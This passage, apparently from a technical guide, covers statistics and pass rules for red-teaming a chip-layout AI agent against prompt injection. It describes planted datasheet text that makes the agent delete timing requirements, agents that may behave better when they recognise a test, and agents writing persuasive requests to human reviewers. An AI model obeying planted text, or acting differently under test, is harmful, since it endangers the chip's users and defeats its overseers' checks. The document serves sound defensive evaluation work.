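- A warning counts as a catch only if it stops the release. If the tool flags the change in a list of 400 warnings and the engineer approves the list, the attack has survived. The team should record the tool's result and the engineer's decision separately.
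- The clean twins have to go through signoff too. A check that also fails on clean designs hasn't detected the attack.

There may be too few completed attacks to estimate reliably how often they survive later design checks. The earlier brake-controller example had three. If all three survived, the observed survival rate would be 100%, but a true rate of only 37% would give the same result about one time in 20.

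The team can get more evidence by making the harmful changes by hand. An engineer deletes the requirement from, say, 20 working designs, completes the flow and runs signoff on each. This tests the checks without deceiving the agent, and it also works for outcomes the agent has so far resisted. The team should include some changes that signoff ought to catch, such as a missing connection, to confirm that the checks are running properly. An agent may make the same edit more clumsily than an engineer and set off other warnings, so the team should report the handmade changes separately from the real attacks.

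If the team then switches the final timing check to the protected $C_0$, the original attack no longer works, because the deleted requirement applies again. The agent may still have produced a layout in which the signal arrives late, but the timing report will now list the violation. The red team should repeat the test after such a change and tell the testers which checks are in place. Signoff will probably catch many attacks easily if they were developed only to fool the agent. Testers who can see the signoff results can instead look for changes that pass, as the memory vendor would.

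## How many clean trials support a pass

Suppose the brake team fixes every weakness it has found, repeats the tests and sees no steered outcomes. A vulnerable agent can also produce an attack success rate of zero if the test is short. How much the result proves depends on how many independent trials the team ran and how often its testers would find a weakness if one existed.

### The bound for zero successes

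Let $p$ be the chance that the steered outcome occurs in one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance that all $n$ of them come out clean is $(1-p)^n$, which shrinks as $p$ grows. The upper 95% confidence bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, and $\ln 0.05$ is close to $-3$, so the bound is roughly $3/n$. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand popularised this "rule of three" among doctors in a 1983 paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

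| Clean trials | Exact bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.30% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.10% |

A test needs at least 299 trials to bring the bound below 1%. In the earlier example, the brake team's agent lost no requirements in 50 runs on the clean twins, so its accident rate could be as high as 5.8%. That is close to its 6% attack success rate, so the example gave only weak evidence that the planted text had any effect.

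In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations, none of which reported a major blood-vessel injury leading to death or the loss of a limb. The upper bounds on the risk of such an injury ranged from 0.4% to 12%. The researchers called it premature or even irresponsible to recommend a technique based on one such series.

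A 95% bound of 1% means that an agent with a true rate of 1% or more would get through 299 trials without a success at most one time in 20. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 1%. Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005) restate the rule: after no events in $n$ patients, three in the next $n$ would still be quite possible. The brake team could run 299 clean trials, see three successes in the next 299, and have no reason to think anything had changed.

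### A thousand hostile encounters

A rate below 1% may sound low, but a deployed agent could read doctored files many times. If 25 projects use the memory and each restarts its flow 40 times, the agent meets the datasheet 1,000 times. To keep the chance of any success below 5%, the team needs

$$1-(1-p)^{1000} < 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p < 1 - 0.95^{1/1000} \approx 0.0051\%.$$

Putting that rate into the zero-success bound gives

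$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} = 1000 \times \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} \approx 58{,}400 \text{ clean trials}.$$

Doing 58,400 full runs, each with a 12-hour limit, would take up to 80 years on one machine. Short runs would take far less time, but that many would still be a very large test.

The figure is also stricter than it looks. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that feeding a rule-of-three bound into further probability calculations compounds the pessimism. Here the team first assumes an unluckily high value of $p$ and then demands a 5% risk even at that value. A Bayesian calculation instead averages over all the possible values of $p$, weighted by how plausible each is. If every value was equally plausible before the test, the chance of at least one success in the next $m$ encounters after $n$ clean trials is

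$$\frac{m}{n+1+m}.$$

With $m = 1{,}000$, this falls to 5% after about 19,000 clean trials.

The result depends heavily on the starting assumption, called the prior. With another standard prior, which puts more weight on values near 0 and 1, only about 9,300 trials are needed. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) show that after ten clean trials, supposedly neutral priors can give a 95% bound anywhere from almost zero to 23.8%. They recommend basing the prior on real knowledge. In their example, none of 167 patients reacted badly to a new X-ray contrast agent, so the rule of three gives a bound of 1.8%. The older agent caused a reaction in only 0.15% of patients, and a prior based on that record lowers the bound to 0.11%.

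A layout agent has no comparable record, and adaptive attackers have broken most published defences for other agents, so an optimistic prior would be hard to justify. The team should treat 19,000 as an illustration, not as a reason to run fewer than 58,400 trials.

Winkler and colleagues also show that a deliberately high estimate can mislead. A screening programme had tested about 13,000 newborns without a false alarm when Smith's daughter became the first to test positive for a rare disorder. The rule of three gave a high false-alarm rate, which made the chance that she had the disorder look like less than 2%. With their best estimate of the false-alarm rate, the chance was about 5%. The brake team could make the same mistake if a requirement disappears during a real project and they use their 5.8% bound as the accident rate, because an exaggerated accident rate makes an attack look less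 likely than it is.

### Clopper-Pearson intervals

The usual error bar for a measured rate $\hat p$ is $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$. If no attack succeeds, $\hat p = 0$ and the error bar has zero width, however few trials were run. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that this method also misses the true rate too often in less extreme cases. In simulated tests with 100 questions, its "95%" intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

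The Clopper-Pearson interval works directly from the probabilities of each count. For $k$ successes in $n$ trials, its upper bound is the value of $p$ at which $k$ or fewer successes would happen only 5% of the time:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}p^j(1-p)^{n-j} = 0.05.$$

When $k=0$, this is the zero-success bound. The brake agent's original 3 successes in 50 trials give an upper bound of 14.8%, more than double the measured rate of 6%.

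The same formula gives the number of trials the team needs if some attacks succeed. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) calculate this in *CORE-RL* for control software that a customer can run but not inspect. They test with random noise rather than injected instructions, but the arithmetic is the same. The middle column gives their numbers, and the last column applies the formula to a stricter target.

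| Successes observed | Trials needed for a bound of 5% at 90% confidence | Trials needed for a bound of 1% at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 299 |
| 1 | 77 | 473 |
| 2 | 105 | 628 |
| 3 | 132 | 773 |

GS and colleagues suggest adding trials as long as certification still looks feasible. This saves work but weakens the guarantee, because the formula assumes that the team chose $n$ in advance. Suppose the team runs 299 trials and, if exactly one attack succeeds, extends the test to 473. An agent with a true attack success rate of 1% would then pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

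Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson and Bayesian intervals because Clopper-Pearson intervals are usually wider than necessary. GS and colleagues choose Clopper-Pearson because it is guaranteed to contain the true rate at least as often as it claims, and in a safety test that guarantee matters more than a narrower interval. The choice makes little difference when no attack succeeds. *NetInjectBench* reports a Wilson upper bound of 1.58% for the defence that allowed no unsafe actions in 240 attacked runs, and the matching Clopper-Pearson bound is 1.53%.

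These intervals all assume that the checking program recognises every success. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, distinguish what a judge records from the harm it is meant to catch. If the brake team's checker detects only 80% of lost requirements, a 1% bound on recorded successes becomes 1.25% for real ones. If the checker catches all 59 varied changes made by hand, the bound on its miss rate is about 5%.

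### Related variants

NetInjectBench's 240 runs are the same 80 attacks on each of three models, so they aren't 240 independent trials. A layout team will have the same problem. If it wrote 30 attacks and made ten variants of each by changing the wording or the block, the variants of one attack would tend to succeed or fail together.

Let $m$ be the number of variants in a family and $\rho$ the correlation between their results. At $\rho = 0$ they are independent, and at $\rho = 1$ they all succeed or fail together. The variance of the measured attack success rate rises by a factor of

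$$D = 1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

With ten variants per family and a correlation of only 0.1, $D = 1 + 9 \times 0.1 = 1.9$. By this measure, 299 trials are equivalent to about 157 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1% to 1.9%. The team would need about 568 trials to lower it to 1% again.

Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that dividing the number of trials by $D$ is an approximation. A more careful method gives each family its own success rate and assumes the rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. For 30 families of ten with the same correlation, this model gives a bound of about 1.4%. The simple correction therefore made the bound too high here, but ignoring the families would have made it too low. If the variants in each family always succeeded or failed together, the team would effectively have only 30 trials and a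 bound of 9.5%.

A clean test can't reveal the correlation, because every result is the same. Methods that estimate uncertainty by resampling the results fail for the same reason. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, warns that its own method gives a zero-width interval when all groups have identical results, and that this doesn't mean the uncertainty is zero. The brake team could estimate the correlation from an earlier version of the agent that still failed sometimes, although the fixes may have changed it.

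*Decision Hijacking* (2026) used 54,060 model calls in its main experiments, but only 510 cases, built from combinations of attacker goals and user contexts. To account for related runs, it calculated confidence intervals by resampling goals and contexts, not individual calls. For a layout agent, the equivalent would be to resample attack pretexts and circuit blocks.

A report also has to count successes and trials in the same unit. Kaur cites Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2, which flagged 4 of 328 prompts after sampling five responses to each. The report doesn't give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640, so readers can't work out how often a user would have received one.

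### How a clean result changes the odds

A confidence bound tells the team which rates are still plausible, but not whether to deploy. Kaur approaches that decision by comparing two hypotheses. Under $H_1$ the system is unsafe and each trial succeeds with probability $q_1$. Under $H_0$ the risk is acceptable and each trial succeeds with a lower probability $q_0$. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is

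$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n.$$

If the odds that the system is unsafe are $O_0$ before the test, they are $O_1 = O_0\Lambda$ afterwards. A small $\Lambda$ is strong evidence of safety, and a $\Lambda$ near 1 is almost no evidence.

Suppose the brake team considers a rate of 1% unsafe and 0.5% acceptable. After 299 clean trials, $\Lambda$ is 0.22, so the odds that the agent is unsafe fall by a factor of 4.5. If the odds were even before testing, the chance that it is unsafe is now 18%. This is weaker evidence than a 95% bound suggests, because even an acceptable agent would produce 299 clean trials only 22% of the time.

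The relative cost of the two possible mistakes determines how small $\Lambda$ has to be. Let $L$ be the cost of deploying an unsafe system divided by the cost of an unnecessary delay. Deployment has the lower expected cost when the odds of an unsafe system are at most $1/L$, which means that

$$\Lambda \le \tau, \quad \text{where} \quad \tau = \frac{1}{L\,O_0}.$$

If an unsafe deployment is 100 times as costly as a delay and the starting odds are even, $\tau$ is 0.01. Kaur gives the number of clean trials this requires when the acceptable rate is half the unsafe one, and recalculating them gives the same results:

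| Unsafe rate | Acceptable rate | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 915 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 92,097 |

A chip that nobody can patch might justify a much higher $L$. But raising $L$ from 100 to 10,000 only doubles the number of trials, while dividing the unsafe rate by ten requires ten times as many. The team should therefore spend more time agreeing on what rate is unsafe than on estimating the exact cost of a recall.

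Counting a more common event can also make a clean result more informative. Kaur notes that a scoring rule that flags borderline cases raises the measured rate, so fewer trials can reveal a problem. The brake team could count attempted edits as well as completed ones. The earlier example had 5 runs with only an attempt and 3 with a completed edit. If the repaired agent did neither in 299 runs, and completed edits again made up three-eighths of the two categories combined, the bound on completed attacks would be about 0.4%. However, that proportion comes from only eight runs, and a fix could change it.

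Kaur concludes that benchmarks are more useful than some critics claim, and that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. If the acceptable failure rate is 0.5% and the unacceptable rate is 1%, a clean result on 520 prompts gives 3.78 bits of evidence for the acceptable rate and a result with one failure gives 2.77, where each bit doubles the odds. These numbers are correct, but both results favour the acceptable rate because an agent with a 1% rate would fail about five times in 520 prompts. The brake team shouldn't be reassured by a result with one successful injection, because the memory vendor could reuse the passage that worked. Kaur treats a reproducible failure as a separate kind of evidence, which shows that the system is capable of the harmful behaviour.

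Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, a security company's laboratory, and may therefore have a stake in how the industry values red-teaming. Kaur claims no new mathematics. The zero-success bound comes from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and the paper's contribution is to apply such calculations to AI developers' claims.

### One campaign, one trial

Kaur argues that an adaptive campaign counts as one trial because the attempts within it are neither independent nor equally likely to succeed. *Cortex* uses the same rule.

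The brake team's attack budget allows five campaigns with up to 160 runs in each. Treating those as 800 independent trials would give a bound of about 0.4%. Treating them as five gives

$$1 - 0.05^{1/5} \approx 45\%.$$

The first figure is the chance that one run succeeds, while the second is the chance that a whole campaign finds something. Bringing the second below 1% would require 299 clean campaigns, which would take the same two testers about four and a half years at five campaigns every four weeks.

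Five campaigns can still be strong evidence if they usually find weaknesses in unsafe systems and rarely succeed against acceptable ones. For one clean campaign, the evidence in bits is

$$\kappa = \left|\log_2\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right|,$$

where $q_1$ and $q_0$ are now the chances that a whole campaign succeeds. If it succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones, a clean campaign is nine times as likely when the system is acceptable, which gives $\log_2 9 = 3.17$ bits. A fixed list of prompts with success rates of 0.1% and 0.05% would need about 4,400 clean results to match it.

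If the campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems but also against 85% of acceptable ones, a clean campaign carries 0.58 bits of evidence. Five of them carry 2.92 bits, less than one clean campaign from the better procedure. Kaur at one point describes the difference between the two procedures as two orders of magnitude, but the published figures give a factor of about 5.4 per campaign. The rates are illustrative and don't come from tests of any real procedure.

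With success rates of 90% and 10%, five clean campaigns would reduce the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of $9^5$, or about 59,000. The same five campaigns leave a bound of 45%. The results differ because the likelihood ratio compares only two possibilities, and in one of them the testers find the weakness 90% of the time. It leaves out a subtler weakness that they would find 40% of the time. They would miss that weakness in all five campaigns about 8% of the time, and each clean campaign would provide only 0.58 bits of evidence against it. The factor of 59,000 therefore applies only to weaknesses as easy to find as those used to estimate $q_1$.

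### Positive controls

To estimate $q_1$, the team needs a positive control, a version of the system that it knows to be vulnerable. For the brake controller, someone outside the red team could remove the standing instruction that protects approved timing requirements, then confirm that at least one planted passage works. The red team would run full campaigns against this version without knowing which version it had. The share of these campaigns that find a weakness is an estimate of $q_1$.

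This estimate is itself uncertain. If testers find the weakness in 9 of 10 campaigns, the measured rate is 90%, but the Clopper-Pearson lower bound is 61%. At that lower bound, with $q_0$ still at 10%, a clean campaign would provide 1.2 bits of evidence instead of 3.17. Ten control campaigns would also take twice as long as the five in the brake team's budget.

The control must resemble the weaknesses that might remain in the real system. If an agent obeys almost any planted text, finding its weakness is little evidence that the testers would find a subtle one. Several controls of varying difficulty would give more useful success rates. Kaur says that developers often build vulnerable reference models but almost never publish how often their testers succeed against them.

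Kaur also warns that a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. If the real agent resists more strongly during tests than in normal use, the rate from the control will be too high and a clean result will look more convincing than it should. Realistic vendor names and ordinary design files make this less likely.

Estimating $q_0$ is harder because the team would need a system it already knows to be acceptable, and establishing that is the purpose of the test. The checker's false-alarm rate is not enough to estimate $q_0$, because an acceptable system may still have a small real weakness that a determined campaign might find.

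The team can use a cautious upper limit for $q_0$ instead, which gives a lower limit on the evidence. With $q_1$ at 90%, the result is not very sensitive to $q_0$ until $q_0$ becomes high:

| $q_0$ | Evidence from one clean campaign |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.32 bits |
| 10% | 3.17 bits |
| 50% | 2.32 bits |
| 85% | 0.58 bits |

A rough limit on $q_0$ may therefore be enough, and extra effort will often be better spent on measuring $q_1$.

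### From tested inputs to an attacker's inputs

The bounds apply to the kinds of attack the team ran. Let $h(x)$ be 1 if input $x$ causes the steered outcome and 0 otherwise, let $Q$ be the distribution of test inputs, and let $P$ be the distribution of inputs the agent will meet in use. Clean trials put an upper limit on $\mathbb{E}_Q[h]$, the average success rate over the test inputs. As Kaur points out, the trials put no limit on $\mathbb{E}_P[h]$ without an assumption that connects $P$ to $Q$.

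Suppose the brake agent ignores planted text in ordinary paragraphs but always obeys text hidden in a drawing. If one test attack in 1,000 uses a drawing, there is a 74% chance that 299 trials include none. The result would then be clean, and the 1% bound would be correct for that mixture of attacks. But a vendor who knew about the weakness would use a drawing every time and always succeed.

Changing only the wording of an attack can greatly change how often it succeeds. *Learning to Inject* reports results for several standard attack wordings against Gemini 2.5 Flash, using the same 949 pairs of user task and attacker's goal. One wording succeeded 0.53% of the time, with an upper confidence bound of 1.23%, while another succeeded 23.6% of the time. The bound applies only to the first wording, so a team that had tested only that one would have badly underestimated the second. The strongest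 wording also depends on the model, since these two did about equally well against GPT-5 Nano.

Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real requests to chatbots. On one measure of text similarity, the test prompts scored 0.18 when compared with each other and 0.057 when compared with the real requests. Those requests came mostly from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the test prompts resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks. A layout team has even less to compare with, because nobody appears to have published a hostile datasheet from a real attack.

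Adaptive campaigns make the connection more plausible because the testers choose their inputs much as an attacker would. If the team assumes that the memory vendor is no more skilled than the testers, has the same access and makes one comparable effort, the 45% bound from five clean campaigns applies to the vendor too. If the vendor made two independent efforts, the bound on its chance of success would rise to 70%, and a more skilled vendor's chance could be higher still. More clean trials would tighten the bound for attackers like the testers, but they wouldn't show whether the vendor is that kind of attacker.

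## Setting a pass rule for safety-critical chips

A pass rule is the set of conditions, fixed before testing, under which the team may deploy the pipeline. If the team writes the rule after seeing the results, with tape-out a month away, it can usually find a threshold that the results meet. For much the same reason, Kaur recommends registering the harm categories, target rates and decision criteria in advance.

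There are four main kinds of rule to choose from:

| Rule | What a pass establishes | How a poor system could pass |
|---|---|---|
| The average attack success rate is below a threshold | The tested attacks, taken together, rarely worked | One attack always works, but many weak ones dilute it |
| No attack in a fixed set succeeds | An upper bound on the success rate for attacks of that kind | The developer trained the model on the set, or the set is too small |
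| No attack succeeds within a stated budget | Testers with that skill, access and time found nothing | The testers are weak, or never try the vulnerable channel |
| The agent has no power to cause the outcome | Planted text can't cause this outcome while the controls work | The controls have a gap, or leave a different harm possible |

### Average success rates

Suppose the red team writes 100 passages for the memory's datasheet. One makes the brake controller's agent drop the timing requirement every time, and the other 99 never work. The average attack success rate is 1%, so the agent passes a rule that requires a rate below 2%. But a vendor who finds the working passage will succeed every time. The team could also lower the average further by adding more weak passages.

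An average is more useful when each successful attack adds about the same amount of harm. If attacks waste 1% of runs, the team loses about 1% of its computing time, whichever passages caused the waste.

Deciding what to base the threshold on is also hard. A team might require its agent to do better than a competitor's published rate, but Chouldechova and colleagues argue that such comparisons are often meaningless. They treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on what counts as success, the attacker's goals, the attack conditions and how the testers combine repeated attempts. Two rates are comparable only if the underlying probabilities are comparable and each test measures its own probability accurately.

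Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two methods for making the language model Llama 2 comply with harmful requests. A published study reported an 89% success rate for one method and 31% for the other. For the first figure, an attack counted as successful if the best of 392 responses was harmful, while the second figure was based on a single response per request. A request with only a 1% chance of success per response would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent harmful requests, without using any attack method, to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, with a setting that made its responses very random. At least one response was harmful for 83% of requests. The best of 17 published attack methods had scored 88%, although with a different judge.

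Errors in scoring cause a separate problem. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, $s$ the share of real successes that the judge recognises and $f$ the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, the expected result is

$$\text{measured rate} = s\alpha + f(1-\alpha).$$

In their illustration, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The measured rates still differ, at 46% and 60%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on the two systems.

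A layout team could run into this with an ordinary checking program. Suppose the threshold is 1%. One agent loses requirements in 0.5% of runs, but it often renames pins, so the checker catches 90% of the losses and wrongly flags 1% of sound runs. The agent's measured rate is about 1.4%, and it fails. Another agent loses requirements in 1.2% of runs, but the checker catches only 70% of the losses and never raises a false alarm. That agent's measured rate is 0.84%, and it passes. To avoid this, the team should measure the checker's errors separately for each agent, as Chouldechova and colleagues recommend for judges.

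They don't object to testers using an attack only to prove that a failure is possible. If one planted passage reliably removes a timing requirement, the team knows it has a problem without comparing the agent to another one.

### Fixed sets and attack budgets

A rule that allows no successful attacks avoids the dilution problem, because a single working passage fails the agent. With a fixed set of attacks, the test also takes few resources to run and is repeatable. But a small set lets through agents that fail rarely, and developers can tune an agent to resist that set without making it any safer against a new passage.

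An attack budget is closer to the memory vendor's position, because the testers revise their passages in response to what the agent does. But the rule rewards a team for hiring poor testers. If one campaign has a 40% chance of finding a weakness, an agent with that weakness passes a one-campaign test 60% of the time and a five-campaign test 8% of the time. A company under schedule pressure will be tempted to buy the one-campaign test. The rule therefore has to specify the number of campaigns and require evidence that these testers can find similar weaknesses.

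An agent that botches most edits, or refuses to touch any script, could pass both tests too.

### Removing the agent's power to do harm

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) assumes that attackers will sometimes fool the model. It recommends that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text should be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. The paper describes six designs that work towards this, two of which suit a layout agent.

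In the first, plan-then-execute, the agent commits to a list of actions before it reads anything from outside. For the brake controller, the plan might be to read the memory's outline, place the memory, connect its power, run the flow and summarise the reports. None of these steps edits a timing requirement, and nothing in the datasheet can add a step.

Planted text can still affect the details of a permitted step. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that plans to email today's schedule to the user's boss. Text hidden in the calendar can't change the plan, but it can change what the email says. Text planted in a datasheet could similarly lead the agent to put the memory in a bad place. The steps also have to be narrow. Allowing the agent to "run a Tcl script" restricts almost nothing, because the script could contain any command the tool accepts.

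The main drawback is that the agent can't invent a new kind of repair, though it can still adjust settings between runs if the plan allows it. If routing fails because the memory's pins face the wrong way, and the plan has no step for rotating the memory, the agent has to stop and ask an engineer.

The second design uses two language models. A privileged model plans the work and uses the tools but never receives outside text. A quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools. For a coding assistant, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that the quarantined model turn third-party documentation into a strictly formatted description, for example one that limits names to 30 characters.

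For the brake controller, the quarantined model could read the datasheet and fill in a form with the supply voltage, the required clearance and the permitted orientations. An ordinary program would then check that each entry is a number within a set range or one of a few allowed choices. The form has no field for a planted sentence about timing. The vendor could still cause a false entry, such as a clearance of 50 micrometres instead of 5, which would waste area but leave the timing requirement in place. Pin names are harder to restrict because the vendor writes them, but the program can replace each with a neutral label such as P17 and restore the real name only when it runs the command.

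The privileged model receives only the information that the form has fields for. If a footnote explains that wires over one corner of the memory disturb its readings, and the form has no field for this, the agent may put wires there. Tool logs must also be reduced to fixed fields, since they repeat vendors' text. The agent would then get error codes and counts instead of full messages, so unusual failures would be harder for it to diagnose.

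Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe these trade-offs but don't measure them. Their ten case studies are designs on paper, so a layout team would have to run its clean twins to find out how many ordinary tasks the agent can still finish. They also doubt that any one design is enough and recommend combining several.

A well-designed pipeline can still have gaps. For example, the agent may have no permission to edit the .sdc file but be able to add a timing exception to a placement script, which the final timing check then loads. A tester can look for such gaps by replacing the language model with a hostile program that has exactly the same permissions, and using it to try to remove the timing requirement. If the tester succeeds, the agent has the power to remove the requirement, however well the model resists planted text. If the tester fails after a thorough search, that is evidence that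 no attack through the agent's actions would work, even one that uses an undetectable backdoor in the model.

The test covers only the outcomes that the tester tries to cause. It also doesn't check whether an agent can persuade a human reviewer. If an engineer can authorise a timing change, an agent following planted instructions could write a convincing request for one. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers approve unsafe actions.

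### Can a measured rate justify deployment?

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees as long as they and their defences depend on current language models. Nasr and colleagues' results support this view. They broke 12 published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. If a low rate mostly reflects how hard the testers tried, it's a poor reason to put an agent in charge of a brake controller's layout.

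There are also good arguments against a ban on measured rates. Engineers routinely accept small measured risks, and human layout engineers lose track of requirements too. Permission systems also have bugs, so confidence in them rests partly on testing. A ban would rule out even agents whose worst failure wastes an afternoon of computing. Kaur argues that a clean result supports a definite claim, as long as the test was large enough for the rate in question.

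How large it must be depends on the rate. Let $N$ be the number of independent trials the team can afford, $r$ the acceptable rate divided by the unsafe rate, and $\tau$ the factor to which a clean result must reduce the odds that the agent is unsafe. The lowest unsafe rate for which the test can do this is about

$$p_{\min} \approx \frac{-\ln \tau}{N(1-r)}.$$

With 1,000 trials and an acceptable rate half the unsafe one, a clean result halves the odds that the system is unsafe only if the unsafe rate is at least 0.14%. By the earlier calculation, a system that will encounter a hostile datasheet 1,000 times needs a rate below about 0.005%, 27 times lower. In such cases, Kaur advises saying openly that clean results can't certify the system and relying on other evidence.

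The two sides disagree mostly about what happens after the first successful attack. A random failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs will probably keep occurring at about that rate, but an attacker who finds a planted passage that works may reuse it on the next customer, so the rate measured before then no longer applies. Repeated attacks are tolerable if they only waste runs, because the engineers notice and stop using the vendor's files. They are much worse if they silently delete a requirement, because the vendor can keep using them until somebody finds a faulty chip.

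A measured rate can justify deployment when the harm is visible and the team can undo it. The team should first remove the agent's ability to make any change that would reach tape-out unnoticed, then use attacks to look for mistakes in the controls.

### Failure rates per hour

Safety engineers already have numerical limits for hardware that fails at random, for example because a component wears out. They express these failures as a rate per hour of operation. If the rate is $\lambda$ and stays constant, the chance of a failure within $t$ hours is

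$$1-e^{-\lambda t}.$$

The same limit doesn't suit injected instructions, because an injection has no constant rate per hour. The attack happens while the supplier is designing the chip, and its chance of success depends on what the attacker writes and how often the agent reads it. Kaur argues that the rate measured in a test depends on the attack procedure, the scoring rule and the sampling method as well as the model, so it can change even when the model hasn't.

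Converting a probability per layout into a rate per hour gives absurd results. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a steered layout reaches the factory, which then makes a million car chips that each run for 5,000 hours. Dividing 0.001 by 5 billion hours gives $2 \times 10^{-13}$ per hour, which looks extremely safe. If the company sells twice as many cars, the figure halves, even though twice as many people would be driving with the defect.

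The calculation also does not account for how the failures are connected. Random faults usually affect one chip at a time, so a second chip can often take over. But if the layout lacks a timing requirement, every chip made from it has the same defect, and a backup of the same design may fail under the same conditions. The deleted requirement is a systematic design error, which ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) lists separately from random hardware errors.

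### ISO/PAS 8800 and Article 15

That document, better known as ISO/PAS 8800, has no general pass mark that the brake team could use instead. Its introduction says that AI is too varied and changes too quickly for detailed requirements that would ensure an acceptably low risk. ISO therefore expects each project to build its own argument that the AI is safe, and one clause discusses the role of quantitative targets in that argument.

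It doesn't cover the layout agent either. It applies to AI installed in series-production road vehicles, excludes the development of AI elsewhere, and gives no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI. Its clause on confidence in tools covers the tools that engineers use to develop the vehicle's own AI. The brake team can still borrow ideas from it, since ISO allows its use as a reference where a field has no guidance. ISO has already marked this first edition for revision.

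Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must resist outsiders' attempts to alter their behaviour, including, where appropriate, through poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets no maximum attack success rate. Article 9 requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", but lets the provider choose them.

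A layout agent is probably not a high-risk system. The relevant category covers AI that is a safety component of certain regulated products, or is itself such a product, and the agent never goes into the car. This is arguable because the amended Act counts AI as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, which a layout agent's failure could do indirectly. But the definition still refers to a component of a product or of an AI system. The introduction to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the amendments, also ties a safety function to the provider's intended purpose.

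Article 15 would not apply directly even to AI inside the brake controller. Motor vehicles are listed in Section B of the Act's Annex I, and only a few other articles apply to products in that section. The requirements could apply to vehicles later if lawmakers write them into vehicle legislation.

Article 15 doesn't yet apply as a general duty to any high-risk system. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products listed in Section A of the same annex.

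### A complete rule for the brake controller

The brake team therefore has to write its own rule. Suppose it has moved the approved timing requirements, $C_0$, out of the agent's reach, requires an engineer's signature for any change, and passes the datasheet through a form. To pass, the pipeline has to meet every condition. The numbers are illustrative.

| Condition | Requirement for a pass |
|---|---|
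| Wasted runs (level 1) | Each campaign's most effective passage wastes at most 10 of 100 runs |
| Poorer designs (level 2) | With pins chosen by the attack, the placement that the predictor ranks first has at most 5% more congestion than the best candidate |
| Harmful edits that a check catches (level 3) | Each campaign's most effective passage makes the agent change a requirement in its working copy in at most 1 of 100 runs |
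| Harmful edits that pass every check (level 4) | None in any run, and a tester using a hostile program with the agent's permissions can't cause one |
| Positive control | In at least 9 of 10 campaigns against versions known to be vulnerable, testers who don't know which version they have find the weakness |
| Ordinary performance | On clean files, the agent finishes at least 45 of 50 layouts that meet all of $C_0$ and gives at most 2 false warnings. It also makes at least 19 of 20 approved changes correctly |
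| Signoff | The normal checks stop all 60 harmful changes that engineers make by hand, covering every outcome in the scope |

The limits for the first two levels are business decisions, because those attacks waste time or reduce quality but leave a working chip. For the first and third levels, the rule uses each campaign's most effective passage, so weak attacks can't dilute a strong one. The testers run that passage on blocks they didn't use during development.

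One successful attack in 100 runs gives an upper bound of about 4.7% on the attack's success rate for that passage on those blocks. The final timing check would catch these edits, but an agent that often follows planted instructions leaves the chip dependent on that one check and wastes the reviewers' attention.

At level 4, the pipeline fails if even one attack succeeds and the testers can reproduce it, no matter how many other attacks they tried. If an attack succeeds once and they can't repeat it, the pipeline should remain unapproved until they find out what happened.

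If the testers miss the target on the positive control, the result is inconclusive, because nobody has shown that these testers would have noticed a weakness. The hostile-program test needs a control as well. Someone outside the red team could leave one protected file writable in a copy of the pipeline and see whether the tester finds it.

The performance condition stops a useless agent from passing, and it may be the hardest one for a heavily restricted agent to meet. If any of the handmade changes gets through signoff, the team has found a level 4 route and has to close it.

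This rule would take the same two testers about twelve weeks, because it requires ten control campaigns and five against the real pipeline. The team could reuse the control results for later versions if the testers, their methods and the likely weaknesses stay much the same.

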